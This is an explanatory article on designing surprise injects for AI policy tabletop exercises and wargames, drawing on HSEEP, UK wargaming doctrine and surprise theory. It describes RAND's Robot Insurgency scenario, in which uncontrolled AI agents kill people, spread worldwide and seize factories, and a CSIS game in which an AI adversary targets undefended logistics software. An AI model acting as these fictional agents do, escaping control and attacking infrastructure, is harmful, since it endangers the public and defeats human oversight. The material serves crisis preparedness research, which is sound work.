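# Designing surprise injects in AI policy wargames and tabletop exercises

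## What exercises and injects are

A crisis exercise gathers the people who would deal with an emergency and takes them through an invented one. While it runs, the organisers feed them news, such as a call from a hospital or a leaked memo. Each piece of news is called an inject. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one from an exercise on artificial intelligence (AI) at RAND, a US research organisation. Players acting as the president's senior security advisers spent the first half of the session on a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and that nobody could trace. The scenario then moved forward a week, and the players learned that the attackers were AI agents under no one's control, which were now spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories.

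Military history has anecdotes both for and against the idea that surprises in an exercise leave people better able to respond to real ones, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) contains one of each. In 1950 Admiral Nimitz told the US Naval War College that so many people had played out the war with Japan in its game room, in so many ways, that nothing in the real war came as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. On the other side, according to the report on a 1902–03 game at the Russian naval academy, an enemy could best beat Russia's Pacific squadrons with a surprise attack before declaring war. Japan made such an attack at Port Arthur in February 1904. Admiral Rozhestvensky had umpired the game and seems to have ignored the report. Neither story is strong evidence. Nimitz was a victor looking back after five years, with no group of officers who had never gamed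 to compare with his own, and the Russian failure may have been due to one admiral rather than the method.

### Tabletop exercises and wargames

The RAND session was a tabletop exercise. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (HSEEP, 2020), the common US doctrine for planning exercises, defines this as a discussion in response to a scenario. A facilitator describes an event at a simulated time and gives the group problems to solve, and the players discuss what they would do without carrying it out.

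A wargame is more demanding than a tabletop exercise because players have to deal with the consequences of their decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that no single definition of a wargame is generally accepted. It doesn't use NATO's definition, which leaves out the players' decisions. In its own working definition, those decisions shape events and are shaped by them. Rex Brynen of McGill University, whom the Ministry quotes, distinguishes games from structured discussions that have "no causal interactivity, adversarial play, or temporal consequences to actions". By that test, some events called wargames are tabletop exercises. The American terms make the distinction even less clear, since a "game" in HSEEP may have consequences that the planners scripted beforehand.

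This difference affects where surprises come from. In a wargame, a player's own move can have consequences two turns later that nobody wanted. In a tabletop exercise, the organisers introduce most new developments, regardless of what the players have said. For example, the second turn of RAND's exercise opened with the rogue agents no matter what advice the players had given in the first.

A control team, which can be one person or several hundred, runs the exercise, delivers the injects and keeps the invented world coherent. In a wargame, the team also adjudicates, meaning it decides the results of the players' actions. The UK Ministry of Defence lists four ways to do this. An adjudicator can rule from professional judgement (free adjudication), apply fixed rules and data (rigid), apply the rules but keep the right to overrule them (semi-rigid), or settle the outcome together with the players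 (consensual). Rigid adjudication needs data, and nobody has data on the outcomes of a contest with runaway AI agents, so an AI exercise has to rely on somebody's judgement at some point, even if dice settle the rest. This gives the adjudicator a good deal of power, and the Ministry advises a light touch because controllers can easily become the dominant player.

In free play, the participants' choices drive events, rather than a prepared script. The term is common, but neither the British nor the American glossary has an entry for it. The nearest equivalent is the Ministry's principle that the players are the protagonists, which comes with a warning against training games with so many predetermined events that the players' decisions no longer matter. Organisers can choose any point between fully open and fully scripted play.

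The official meaning of "inject" is narrower than the everyday one. In HSEEP, an inject is an entry in the master scenario events list, a timeline of scripted events and expected player actions. A controller delivers it in the name of someone who is not taking part. Strictly, the word belongs to operations-based exercises, in which people use radios and staff a command post, but organisers of tabletop exercises use it too. British planners separate the message from the event behind it. A regional power cut is an event, a hospital's failing generator is an incident within that event, and the ward manager's phone call telling the players about the generator is the "injection". This distinction lets a designer present the same event as a clear report or as a rumour that may be wrong.

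### From briefing to debrief

Suppose a ministry sets aside a morning to rehearse its response to the theft of an advanced AI model, and follows the HSEEP order of events. At nine the exercise director welcomes twenty officials. A short briefing covers their roles and the rules, and includes an assurance that nobody is there to find fault. At half past nine the facilitator presents the opening situation, in which an AI company has told the ministry that someone copied its newest model and that it suspects a member of staff. The players work out what they know, whom they would call and what powers they have, perhaps in smaller groups, each with its own facilitator.

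The first inject comes at about ten, when the control team gives only the press officer an email from a journalist who already has the story. The evaluators record whether she tells the others and how quickly. At half past ten the scenario jumps ahead two days, and everyone learns that the model is now on a public file-sharing site. This second inject is much more disruptive, because the plan the group has just made no longer fits.

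A contingency inject is a prompt that controllers hold in reserve in case players fail to do what the planners expected. For example, if the planners assumed that someone would warn allied governments by half past eleven and nobody has, the control team can have an ally's ambassador call to ask why she is reading about events in the newspapers.

When play stops at noon, the players discuss what went well and badly while they still remember it. American planners call this meeting a hotwash. The staff then hold their own meeting, and HSEEP planners use "debrief" only for that one. In ordinary speech "debrief" covers both meetings, and the British term is "after action review". In the following weeks, the evaluators turn their notes into an after-action report with a list of corrections, each with a deadline and someone responsible.

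A wargame on the same theme would begin and end in much the same way, but in the middle the players would submit moves, an adjudicator would rule on them, and the rulings would supply the news for the next round. A ruling and an inject can look identical to the players. If the ambassador calls, only the control team knows whether the call is a response to something the players did or was scheduled for 11:30.

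American planners typically write the response they expect from players next to every entry on the events list. To do that, they must have foreseen the event and decided what a good response looks like, so only the players are surprised. This works for practising a known procedure, but it is a poor fit for events whose right response nobody knows, which make up much of what an AI exercise deals with.

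### What an exercise is for

Some exercises train people, some test a plan, and others explore a poorly understood problem. Many are also meant, at least partly, to persuade. The UK Ministry of Defence recognises the first three purposes, distinguishing games for education and training, games that examine a plan, and games that inform a decision. The American doctrine, HSEEP, describes persuasion more mildly, as a change in participants' perceptions, and counts it among the proper aims of a tabletop exercise.

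Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College advised in 1966 that a game should have one main objective, either to give commanders experience of making decisions or to give them information for decisions. The Ministry repeats this advice but adds that a game built for one purpose usually has some benefit for the other. The advice applies more strictly to injects, because an inject that helps one purpose can ruin another.

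Whether the ambassador's phone call is a good inject depends on the purpose of the morning. If it is for training, the call helps, because the officials get to practise briefing an ally, which they would otherwise have missed. If it is a test of the ministry's plan, the call hides the plan's failure to prompt anyone to contact the ally first. An evaluator who had not noted that gap by 11.29, before the call, will report that the ministry briefed its allies, although it did so only because the ambassador phoned.

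Softening bad results causes a similar problem. Controllers sometimes pull results back towards the average so that a session can meet its training objectives, a practice the UK Ministry of Defence calls moderation. Without it, a team that loses everything in the first hour has nothing left to practise on for the remaining three. But if the purpose is to explore, that early collapse may be the game's most valuable result, and the Ministry cautions that moderation can hide how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck.

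How surprising an inject should be also depends on the purpose of the exercise. To test a plan, an inject has to fall within what the plan claims to cover. Testing a hospital's ransomware plan with an attack by self-directing AI agents would show only that the plan was written for ransomware. Every group also has to receive the same inject, or their results are hard to compare. Someone exploring an unfamiliar problem, however, wants an inject that no plan covers.

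Persuasion is the purpose that conflicts most with the others. An inject meant to persuade should be vivid and easy to retell, but neither quality makes the event more likely. As the Ministry puts it, games can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, makes roughly this complaint about the AI industry's own rehearsals. He discusses *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), an October 2026 report on the companies' worst-case planning. By his account of the report, the event the companies have in mind is most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water, and their preparations include a push to educate members of Congress. He objects that cybersecurity debates have relied on such scenarios for thirty years, that the scenarios treat catastrophe as inevitable, and that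 the news media then take them as evidence of the threat. He is right that a scenario is not evidence of its own likelihood, but that doesn't settle how real the threat is or whether the rehearsals make the companies' staff better at handling an attack.

Organisers do not always distinguish between the purposes. Smith and colleagues present RAND's sessions as research into which questions, capabilities and plans a crisis would call for. RAND's web page *"Day After" AGI Games* describes the same series as a way for participants to improve their decision-making in a crisis. The series could be both, but organisers would need good notes to support the research claim and evidence that participants changed to support the training claim.

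### Where the surprise comes from

Organisers can introduce a surprise in four ways. They can script an event in advance and release it at a chosen moment. They can use chance and hidden facts, where a die or card decides whether something happens, or players discover something that was true from the start only if they look for it. They can include a human opponent who is trying to win and does something that neither the other players nor the organisers had planned for. They can also take players through several alternative futures, and surprise them when a choice that looked sensible in one fails in the next.

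The UK Ministry of Defence considers thinking opponents and chance the main sources of uncertainty in a wargame. A tabletop exercise usually has neither, so it relies on the script. Any of the four can produce an event that only startles the players or one that overturns their understanding of how the world works.

### Who runs AI governance exercises

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run "hundreds" of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) A session in the Day After series lasts two hours and has ten to sixteen players, who need no preparation, so the centre can repeat it with many groups. The series continues, with a report on a biological scenario by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) in *Infinite Potential*.

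Players sometimes stand in for the people whose decisions the exercise imitates. Across the four runs that Smith and colleagues describe, current or former government principals and staff filled 17 of the 50 seats, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the other 33. Funding came from RAND's own income and from philanthropic donors, including Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

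Smaller research groups run role-playing games on the same theme, such as Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercise. Government exercises on AI mostly focus on cyber defence, with companies taking part. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes a four-hour tabletop exercise in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, where more than 50 experts from US agencies, foreign governments and industry worked through an incident. In April 2026 the US Army held its second AI tabletop exercise, with senior executives from more than a dozen firms, including Google, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. The Army wanted advice on where to invest in automated defences, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026).

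The organisers of the 2024 exercise did not reveal which incident they simulated, which Axios describes as standard practice. Outsiders therefore cannot judge the injects in many of these events, and the public evidence comes disproportionately from organisers who choose to publish.

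## What counts as a surprise, and to whom

How surprising an inject is depends on what each person expected, so a designer cannot judge it from the inject alone. The ambassador's call may startle the officials, but not the control team, who scheduled it. It may also surprise some officials less than others. One who spent years in diplomacy may have been wondering since ten o'clock why no ally had called.

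### Timing, odds and imagination

An event can surprise people in three ways. They may have expected it without knowing when it would come, as people in a city on a fault line expect an earthquake. They may have thought of it but judged it improbable. Or they may never have thought of it at all. Examples of this third kind can only come from the past, because anyone who names a future event has already thought of it. The kamikaze attacks were one example for the US Navy, if Admiral Nimitz remembered correctly.

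An inject about an expected event can test whether players are ready for it at a bad moment, such as when a major AI provider goes down on a public holiday. If players thought the event improbable, they probably have no plan for it, and the exercise lets them see the consequences. Designers cannot deliberately write an inject about an event that no one has conceived of.

Futures researchers call an improbable event with large effects a wild card. According to doc.surf's *Wild card (foresight)*, the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, BIPE Conseil and the Institute for the Future first defined the term in 1992, and John Petersen later popularised it with his book *Out of the Blue*. *Wild Cards*, from Petersen's own Arlington Institute, also requires the event to be global, fast-moving, potentially disruptive and beyond the control of any single institution. That would exclude many events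 a ministry might want to rehearse, such as the theft of one company's AI model, so the broader 1992 definition suits exercises better.

Wild cards become less surprising over time. In *How "Wild Cards" May Reshape Our Future*, Petersen (2009) wrote that some of the wild cards he had examined ten years earlier "no longer appear so wild", among them a stock-market crash and terrorism that overwhelms government defences. Anyone who reuses an old set of AI event cards should expect some of them to have lost their surprise too.

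A black swan is different from a wild card, although people often use the two terms interchangeably. In *The Black Swan* (2007), Nassim Taleb applied the name to an event that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to, that has an extreme impact, and that people explain afterwards as though they could have seen it coming. Unlike a wild card, which someone has listed as possible but unlikely, a black swan is missing from the list, so a published catalogue of future black swans is a catalogue of wild cards. Taleb also made the idea relative to the observer. In his example, a turkey that a butcher has fed for a thousand days is surprised when the butcher kills it, but the butcher is not.

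### Situational and fundamental surprise

Two equally improbable events can differ in how much they make a person rethink their beliefs about the world. Zvi Lanir, an Israeli writer on intelligence, drew this distinction in a 1983 book on the Yom Kippur War. A situational surprise is unexpected but fits the person's existing picture of how things work, while a fundamental surprise shows that the picture is wrong.

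Lanir illustrated the difference with a story about the dictionary-maker Noah Webster, which Woods, Dekker and colleagues also use in their work on human error. Webster came home early and found his wife in the arms of a servant. She said he had surprised her, and he replied that she had astonished him. He had been wrong about his marriage, while she had only misjudged when he would return.

Wears and Webb (2011), in *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, list four differences that Lanir found between situational and fundamental surprises. Fundamental surprises refute basic beliefs, they are hard to learn from, and nobody can say beforehand what to watch for. The fourth difference is that a warning can prevent a situational surprise, whereas the warning of a fundamental surprise is itself the shock. For example, a company that learns that a thief will copy its model can change the locks first.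 But officials who believe that only people steal models will be surprised as soon as they hear that a model is about to copy itself out of the building.

Lanir's main example of a fundamental surprise was the war that began when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. *Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira, 2025) quotes his reason, which was that the war showed Israelis that their image of their own military and social strength was flawed. *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* (Bar, 2025) classes the same attack as situational. Israeli intelligence was watching those two armies more closely than anything else and had ample signs of an attack, but interpreted them through a preconception that ruled one out. Chaim Bar-Lev, a former Israeli chief of staff, thought the Arab armies had achieved surprise only in their timing, though *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (Shlaim,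 1976) says that the method and place of the attack arguably surprised Israel too.

Lanir seems to be right by his own definition, since a preconception that rules out an attack is a belief about how the world works. But Bar asks whether the intelligence service already covered the threat, and this test helps explain how quickly people recover. In 1973 Israel could turn to sources on Egypt and Syria that it had been holding back. After the Iranian revolution, which Bar counts as a fundamental surprise, Western agencies knew so little about the clergy who had taken power that the new regime puzzled them for years. Players who face a fundamental surprise in an exercise may also lack the people and knowledge they need, and they may not discover this in two hours.

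Bar's examples also show that a fundamental surprise can be something people had already thought of. In 1945, Japan's leaders knew of the science behind the atomic bomb but thought a bomb infeasible. A fundamental surprise can also be a small discovery that contradicts something everyone took for granted, without the extreme impact of a black swan.

Wears and Webb describe a case that contained both kinds of surprise. A network component failed at a large teaching hospital and took down nearly all its computer systems for 67 hours. The hospital had suffered a similar failure thirteen years before, and its staff coped well. They tracked patients with armbands meant for mass-casualty incidents, and finance staff, who could no longer send bills, carried orders and test results around the building. It took about 36 hours to fully understand why the system would not restart. Years earlier, an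 abandoned project had changed the permissions on the start-up files, which locked the IT department out.

For the IT staff this was a fundamental surprise, because they had believed they understood what they were running. Most of the hospital kept to the explanation of a broken part, which had come first and was easier to grasp. Its review produced 104 lessons, nearly all local and technical. If an exercise starts with a familiar-looking crisis and only later hints at a stranger cause, designers should expect many players to hold on to the familiar explanation too, unless the control team confirms the new one. RAND's control team does this when it reveals the rogue agents.

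### Surprise as a number

Information theory offers a way to measure the part of surprise that comes from low odds. If a person gave an event the probability *p* before it happened, the surprise in bits is

surprise = −log₂ *p*

Surprisal measures, in bits, how unexpected an event is to a person, based on the probability they gave it beforehand. An event they were certain of gives 0 bits, one at 50% gives 1 bit, and one at 25% gives 2. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. Because the scale is logarithmic, surprisal adds up across independent events, so two events at 25% each give 4 bits together. The University of Missouri–St. Louis lists data compression and the tracking of genetic relatedness among its uses.

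Suppose players are investigating an untraced cyberattack when the control team reveals that AI agents carried it out. A player who had given that explanation a 5% probability gets −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits of surprise, slightly more than from seeing a fair coin land heads four times in a row. Another player had given it 60%, because she was invited to an AI exercise and expected an AI twist. She gets 0.7 bits, less than from a single coin toss. The same inject was about six times as surprising to the first player as to the second.

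An organiser therefore has to calculate a group's surprise player by player. If half the table gave the event a 5% chance and half gave it 60%, the average surprise is 2.5 bits. Averaging the probabilities first would give 32.5%, or only 1.6 bits, which understates how much the event surprised the players who thought it unlikely.

The measure gives no sensible figure for an event that a player never thought of, because there is no probability to put into the formula. A careful player might reserve 2% for "something I haven't considered", and the reveal would then score 5.6 bits, but that figure measures only her surprise that her list of suspects was wrong. It doesn't reflect which new suspect turned up. If a player declares an event impossible and it happens, the score is infinite, which may be a fair description of a fundamental surprise but can't be usefully averaged with other scores.

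Improbable events also often fail to surprise anyone, as with the exact order of a well-shuffled pack of cards, which carries about 226 bits of information. In *Making Sense of Surprise*, Maguire, Maguire and Keane investigated whether surprise comes instead from the effort of making sense of events. They gave people short scenarios and had them rate both the probability and the surprisingness of outcomes that fitted or broke an expectation. If surprise does come from that effort, an inject that arrives with a full explanation will feel less surprising than the same event left unexplained, even though both are equally improbable. A control team that wants to surprise the players can therefore announce the event at once and withhold the cause until the players have struggled for a while to explain it.

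### What the invitation gives away

The difference between 5% and 60% can arise before an exercise begins. When Smith and colleagues recruited officials for RAND's exercises, they started with people whose offices were significantly involved in AI policy, and they chose outside analysts for their familiarity with AI. The series also has "AGI" in its name, so it is unsurprising that players in the first half were already debating whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent was behind the attack. Other organisers face the same problem. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France where senior officials played cabinet members facing an AI-enabled crisis. The sessions were part of a programme built around an international report on AI safety.

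Injects are less surprising to people who have played before. Girven reported that RAND had run nine AGI crisis scenarios 52 times by October 2025. Anyone who returns for a second session knows that the situation will change halfway through, probably for the worse.

An organiser who wants the AI cause to come as a surprise could call the event an infrastructure exercise, invite people for their part in crisis response rather than their interest in AI, and mention AI in the opening briefing only where a real briefing would. The drawbacks are that busy officials want to know why they should give up a morning, AI specialists may not come, and people who feel tricked may not return. If the exercise is meant to collect expert opinion on rogue AI, the organiser should say so and accept a less surprising reveal.

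Designers can also keep the AI title and vary the culprit. If AI agents caused the crisis in only one exercise out of four, a regular player with no other evidence should give AI a 25% chance, and the reveal again carries 2 bits of surprise. The title can even make a different culprit more surprising. A player who gives AI 60% and a disgruntled employee 10% gets 3.3 bits from learning that the employee did it. Officials who are primed to suspect AI might benefit more from that exercise than from another in which AI is the culprit.

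### Schelling's impossible list

So far, the designer has known the surprise and the players have not. Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, was interested in what the designer does not know either. In a 1987 essay on war games, quoted at length in the blog post *Thomas Schelling* (2020), he granted that games motivate people and let them try out policies they would not yet propose seriously. But he thought neither benefit showed that a game could discover anything ordinary analysis could not. To show that one could, he offered what he called an impossibility theorem: no one, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

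1. An analyst working alone can consider only what occurs to him.
2. Some things that matter would never occur to him, however long he worked.
3. Some of those things will occur to other people, who have different information and aims.
4. In a game, those people act on their ideas, and the analyst has to respond.

So a game can show the analyst something that his own analysis could not. The opening premise is true by definition, and few people would dispute that everyone has blind spots. The argument can fail in its claims about other people, because those depend on who the other people are. Opponents who share the analyst's profession and have read the same books may also share his blind spots. By Nimitz's account, none of his navy's many players thought of the kamikaze.

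Schelling argued in 1964 that a conversation with colleagues cannot replace a game, because a game has at least two groups making decisions, and neither knows all that the other knows or intends. The groups misread each other's signals, and people who plan together in one room cannot generate those misunderstandings. He made this argument in an exchange of drafts with Robert Levine and William Jones that circulated inside RAND. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine thought the issues were still relevant enough to republish the whole exchange in 1991. Levine worried that players differ from the people they imitate, so a surprising move may reveal something about the player and nothing about a real foreign leader. This is a good reason to check the ideas that come out of a game, but it does not show that the analyst would have had them without it.

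Schelling's games surprised him. In an interview with WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, he recalled expecting it to be easy to push two teams to the brink of nuclear war. The first game he took part in was set up to study what would happen at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, the US nuclear bomber force, but after many games, nothing much had ever happened there. The players showed more restraint than he had expected, although players who know they are in a game may not behave as they would in a real crisis.

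The theorem implies that injects cannot surprise their author, who has already thought of them, but they only need to surprise the players. An event that has become dull to the designer after several rewrites may still carry 4 or 5 bits of surprise for a treasury official who has never thought about it. Designers are bad at judging how much an inject will surprise others. Schelling compared the problem to drawing a picture with a face hidden in it: the artist cannot tell how hard the face is to find, because he cannot stop seeing it. A designer should therefore test an inject on people who resemble the players and did not help write it.

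Chance can produce situations that an exercise's designer did not foresee. A set of 20 event cards contains 1,140 combinations of three, and no designer has thought through all of them. But the designer wrote every card, so only the interactions between events are new. A live opponent can go further by choosing moves that nobody wrote down. CSIS's *Red Kraken* had an AI agent play the adversary in an exercise on a Taiwan crisis. While the American side defended a broad range of targets, the agent turned to logistics software that they had left undefended. But an adjudicator has to rule on an opponent's move and may reject a novel one as unrealistic, as an adjudicator in 1940 might well have rejected kamikaze attacks.

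### Deep uncertainty

People who run AI exercises often say they work under deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines this as a condition in which experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on the right model of how the system works, the probabilities of the important variables, or how to value the possible outcomes.

In ordinary risk, people know enough about how events unfold, how likely they are and how to value the outcomes to calculate with them. A motor insurer does not know which drivers will crash this year, but it has a usable model of accident risk, decades of claims data and known repair costs. A ministry responding to the theft of an AI model from its country has none of these. Its advisers disagree about whether wide access to the model would help attackers more than defenders. They have no record of similar thefts from which to estimate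 the chance of serious misuse. Even if they agreed on what would happen, some would accept more surveillance of computer networks to prevent it and others would not.

If every outcome is given equal odds, the probabilities depend on how someone lists the outcomes. A commenter on the forum post *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* objects that a person who knows nothing about the odds can always use this method, giving each of *n* outcomes a probability of 1/*n* and calculating as usual. With three suspects for a cyberattack (a state, a criminal gang and an AI agent), the AI agent's probability is one in three. If an analyst splits "a state" into four named countries, there are six suspects and the AI agent's probability falls to one in six, although nobody has learned anything. Equal odds also don't settle disputes over models or values. Exercise designers can borrow from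 methods for choosing a policy under deep uncertainty without first agreeing on the odds.

Deep uncertainty and surprise can occur separately. A roulette player whose number comes up gets more than 5 bits of surprise, even though everyone knows the odds. An official who has no idea who attacked the power grid is deeply uncertain but might find no answer surprising.

The measure of surprise therefore still works when nobody can give reliable odds for the event itself, because it uses the player's own estimate, even if that estimate is badly wrong. If she gave the rogue agents a 5% chance, the reveal gives her 4.3 bits of surprise, whether the right figure was 1%, 50% or unknowable.

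## Events written in advance

Most surprises in a tabletop exercise come from a script, which American planners keep in the master scenario events list (MSEL). Controllers and evaluators have the list, but players do not.

The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* asks planners to list each event's number, scenario time, type, channel, sender, recipient, message, expected response and the objective it serves, along with any notes. A short version of the list gives each event one spreadsheet row so that controllers can follow it during play. A long version adds the exact words for anyone playing a part.

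### One inject in full

The Massachusetts state government's website has a blank *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form* for writing up a single inject. A planner might complete it as follows for the email that reaches the press officer at ten o'clock in the ministry's exercise on the stolen AI model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event number | 4 |
| Event time | Expected: 10:00. Actual: (the controller fills this in) |
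| Via | Email |
| Objective | Find out whether the ministry shares outside information quickly and agrees on one public statement |
| Who delivers | A controller playing a newspaper's technology reporter |
| Recipient player | The press officer only |
| Event description | An employee of the AI company has told the newspaper about the theft. The company does not know this yet. |
| Inject | "EXERCISE ONLY. I understand someone has copied the company's newest model and that your ministry knows. We publish at noon. Is it true, and should people be worried?" |
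| Expected actions | The press officer tells the senior official within five minutes. She neither confirms nor denies the theft. Someone calls the company before she replies. |
| Expected outcome | By 10:25 the group has a short statement that the company has seen, and knows who will deliver it. |
| Notes | (The evaluator records what happened) |

The form separates the event from the inject because the controller has to know more than the players can learn from the message. If the press officer rings the reporter back and asks how he knows, the controller playing the reporter needs an answer that fits what the other players will hear later. In large exercises, a "ground truth advisor" keeps these details consistent. HSEEP also advises planners to mark every message as part of an exercise, because this email could cause real alarm if someone forwarded it outside the room.

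Expected actions also differ from expected outcomes. The press officer may do everything right, and the group may still have no statement by 10:25 because nobody at the table has the authority to approve one. An evaluator who recorded only her actions would miss that problem.

Players sometimes act earlier than the planners expected. If someone phones the company at 9:50, before the email arrives, the controllers should write down the time and let play continue.

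The ambassador's call at 11:30 is a contingency inject, so its form needs an extra line saying to send it only if nobody has contacted an allied government. In the American system, the MSEL manager, who keeps the injects on schedule, decides whether to release it. A prompt like this can get a stalled group moving, but a strong one also gives away what the players should work out themselves. The designer could prepare a weaker one to try first, such as a note in which the foreign ministry asks whether there is anything it should know.

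### What an expected action assumes

The "expected actions" box is easy to fill in for the reporter's email, because press offices deal with leaks regularly and usually have a procedure. The press officer knows the procedure too, but she doesn't know when she will need it.

Most of her surprise therefore comes from the timing. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that a reporter will contact her during the two and a half hours of play. The enquiry then carries only 0.3 bits of surprise. If she considers all fifteen ten-minute periods equally likely, its arrival in one particular period adds 3.9 bits. That figure depends on how finely she divides the morning (five-minute periods would add another bit), but the timing accounts for most of the total on any sensible division.

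Surprises of timing are worth testing because they can make a plan fail even if everyone knows it by heart. For example, if the email arrives while the senior official is speaking, the press officer has to decide whether to interrupt him.

The box for expected actions is much harder to fill in when nobody has a procedure for the event, as with the reveal of the rogue agents in RAND's exercise. A planner might write "the group contacts Beijing", but a group with good reasons not to would then get a bad mark for disagreeing with the planner. RAND's researchers avoid this by scripting the events and leaving the response open. In place of an emergency planner's expected actions, Smith and colleagues list questions, such as what new actions the players would take now that they know the agents are spreading.

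### RAND's two turns

RAND has used this format since the early 1990s, when it ran exercises on nuclear proliferation for the US Air Force. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, report that 239 people took part in at least one of four scenarios. In groups of six to twelve, they advised a fictional president on "the day of" a crisis, then on "the day after" someone had used a nuclear weapon. They then went back to "the day before", months or years earlier, to consider what policies might have prevented the crisis or limited the damage. Each step ended with a memo to the president.

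The AGI exercises run the first two steps as turns and only sometimes add the third. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about a crisis, and takes questions. A facilitator then leads a discussion of the players' aims, options and the likely consequences. In the second turn, the expert reports that the crisis has changed, "usually for the worse" in the words of Smith and colleagues, but sometimes only in an unexpected direction. At the end, the facilitator asks the players to judge the advice they gave in the first turn.

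The scenarios take place twelve to eighteen months in the future, and players assume that politics and technology are otherwise much as they are now. This leaves less to explain, which matters in a two-hour session. Even with no time spent on a briefing, thirteen players sharing the session equally would have about nine minutes each.

### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran its scenario about the runaway agents, called Robot Insurgency, four times over two months starting in spring 2025. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor, and the participants played the other members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee. Participants represented the interests of their assigned offices but did not have to imitate any real officeholder.

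The cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power. Intelligence reports described similar attacks around the world.

The players' advice to the president depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act before China could move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they thought the United States would immediately need China's help to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. These responses conflicted, because a government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

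The players therefore looked for no-regret options, meaning actions worth taking whoever was behind the attack. They named three:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

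Isolating a data centre cuts off everyone who depends on it, including hospitals and banks, and players in all four runs doubted that the government could carry out a large-scale shutdown. They asked for a list of the most vulnerable systems so that they could shut down some and leave the rest running. The players themselves judged these options "no-regret" during the discussion, and nobody tested that judgement against what each culprit would do next.

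The second turn revealed the AI agents, which had no known motives and did not communicate. All four groups wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. All four also wanted international cooperation, including with China, and thought a private channel to Beijing would have to exist before such a crisis began. One group pointed out that agents that had spread so widely would probably have compromised the communications networks governments would need to coordinate.

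In the two runs that discussed the public's role at length, some players wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that people would destroy equipment the country needed to recover.

RAND analysts drew these findings from notes taken during the discussions. They looked for the judgements that players' advice depended on and the capabilities and plans that players wanted, including needs that players only implied. This method shows what informed people ask for in an unfamiliar crisis, but it does not measure how surprised they were, whether their proposals would work or whether they left better prepared.

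It also doesn't report how many players changed their advice after the reveal. This would have been easy to record, because the facilitator already asked players to reassess their first-turn advice. RAND could have counted the changes if each player had written down a suspect and a recommendation before and after the second briefing.

### What the first turn already suggested

The script may have produced some of the agreement between the four groups. Smith and colleagues' main finding is that players needed to know who had attacked, but in the first turn they faced an attack by an unknown party and were asked who had done it. In the scenario summary, the government is already considering shutting down digital systems "to contain AI agents", so it is less impressive that all four groups discussed shutdowns, or that some players suspected an AI agent before the reveal.

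The incompatibility of the responses is stronger evidence because, although a designer can make attribution the main topic of a discussion, the conflict between confronting China and needing its help would exist in any real crisis with the same suspects. The objection about compromised communications is also useful, since only one group raised it and it was not among the script's questions.

### Other second turns

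By October 2025, players had spent more than 1,400 hours in RAND's AGI exercises, according to Girven. The reports on individual scenarios show that the scenarios' second turns differ in how much damage they add and in other ways.

Shamir and colleagues used one of the better pre-written events in their European exercises. The fifteen to twenty players in each session represented a government that had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model that criminals were now using for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first turn, the government had some power over the developer, but using it would mean admitting a failure and harming a company it had supported. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, which anyone could download and run on their own computers. Restricting FlowGPT would no longer stop the criminals, because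 they could switch to the new model.

This twist makes the crisis worse by removing the players' best option, so they cannot respond by doing more of what they have just agreed on. Policymakers can also prepare for such a surprise. The officials could leave the session asking what their government would do about a model that no company controls, even if nothing like FlowGPT ever exists.

Officials in the European sessions had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. This was one of the most useful findings of the sessions, and a contingency inject could have hidden it. A message from the prime minister declaring an emergency, for example, might have ended the debate before anyone noticed that the thresholds were missing.

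*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran six times, in which the event in each turn is news about AGI rather than an attack. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that China's Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government support. The company's claim could be good news, a danger or an exaggeration. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or slow China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Both groups needed to know whether the claim was true, but the government had no quick way to check.

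The same second turn therefore divided the players by what they already believed about AI. The inject is useful for exploring disagreement but poorly suited to testing a procedure, since no single response could count as correct.

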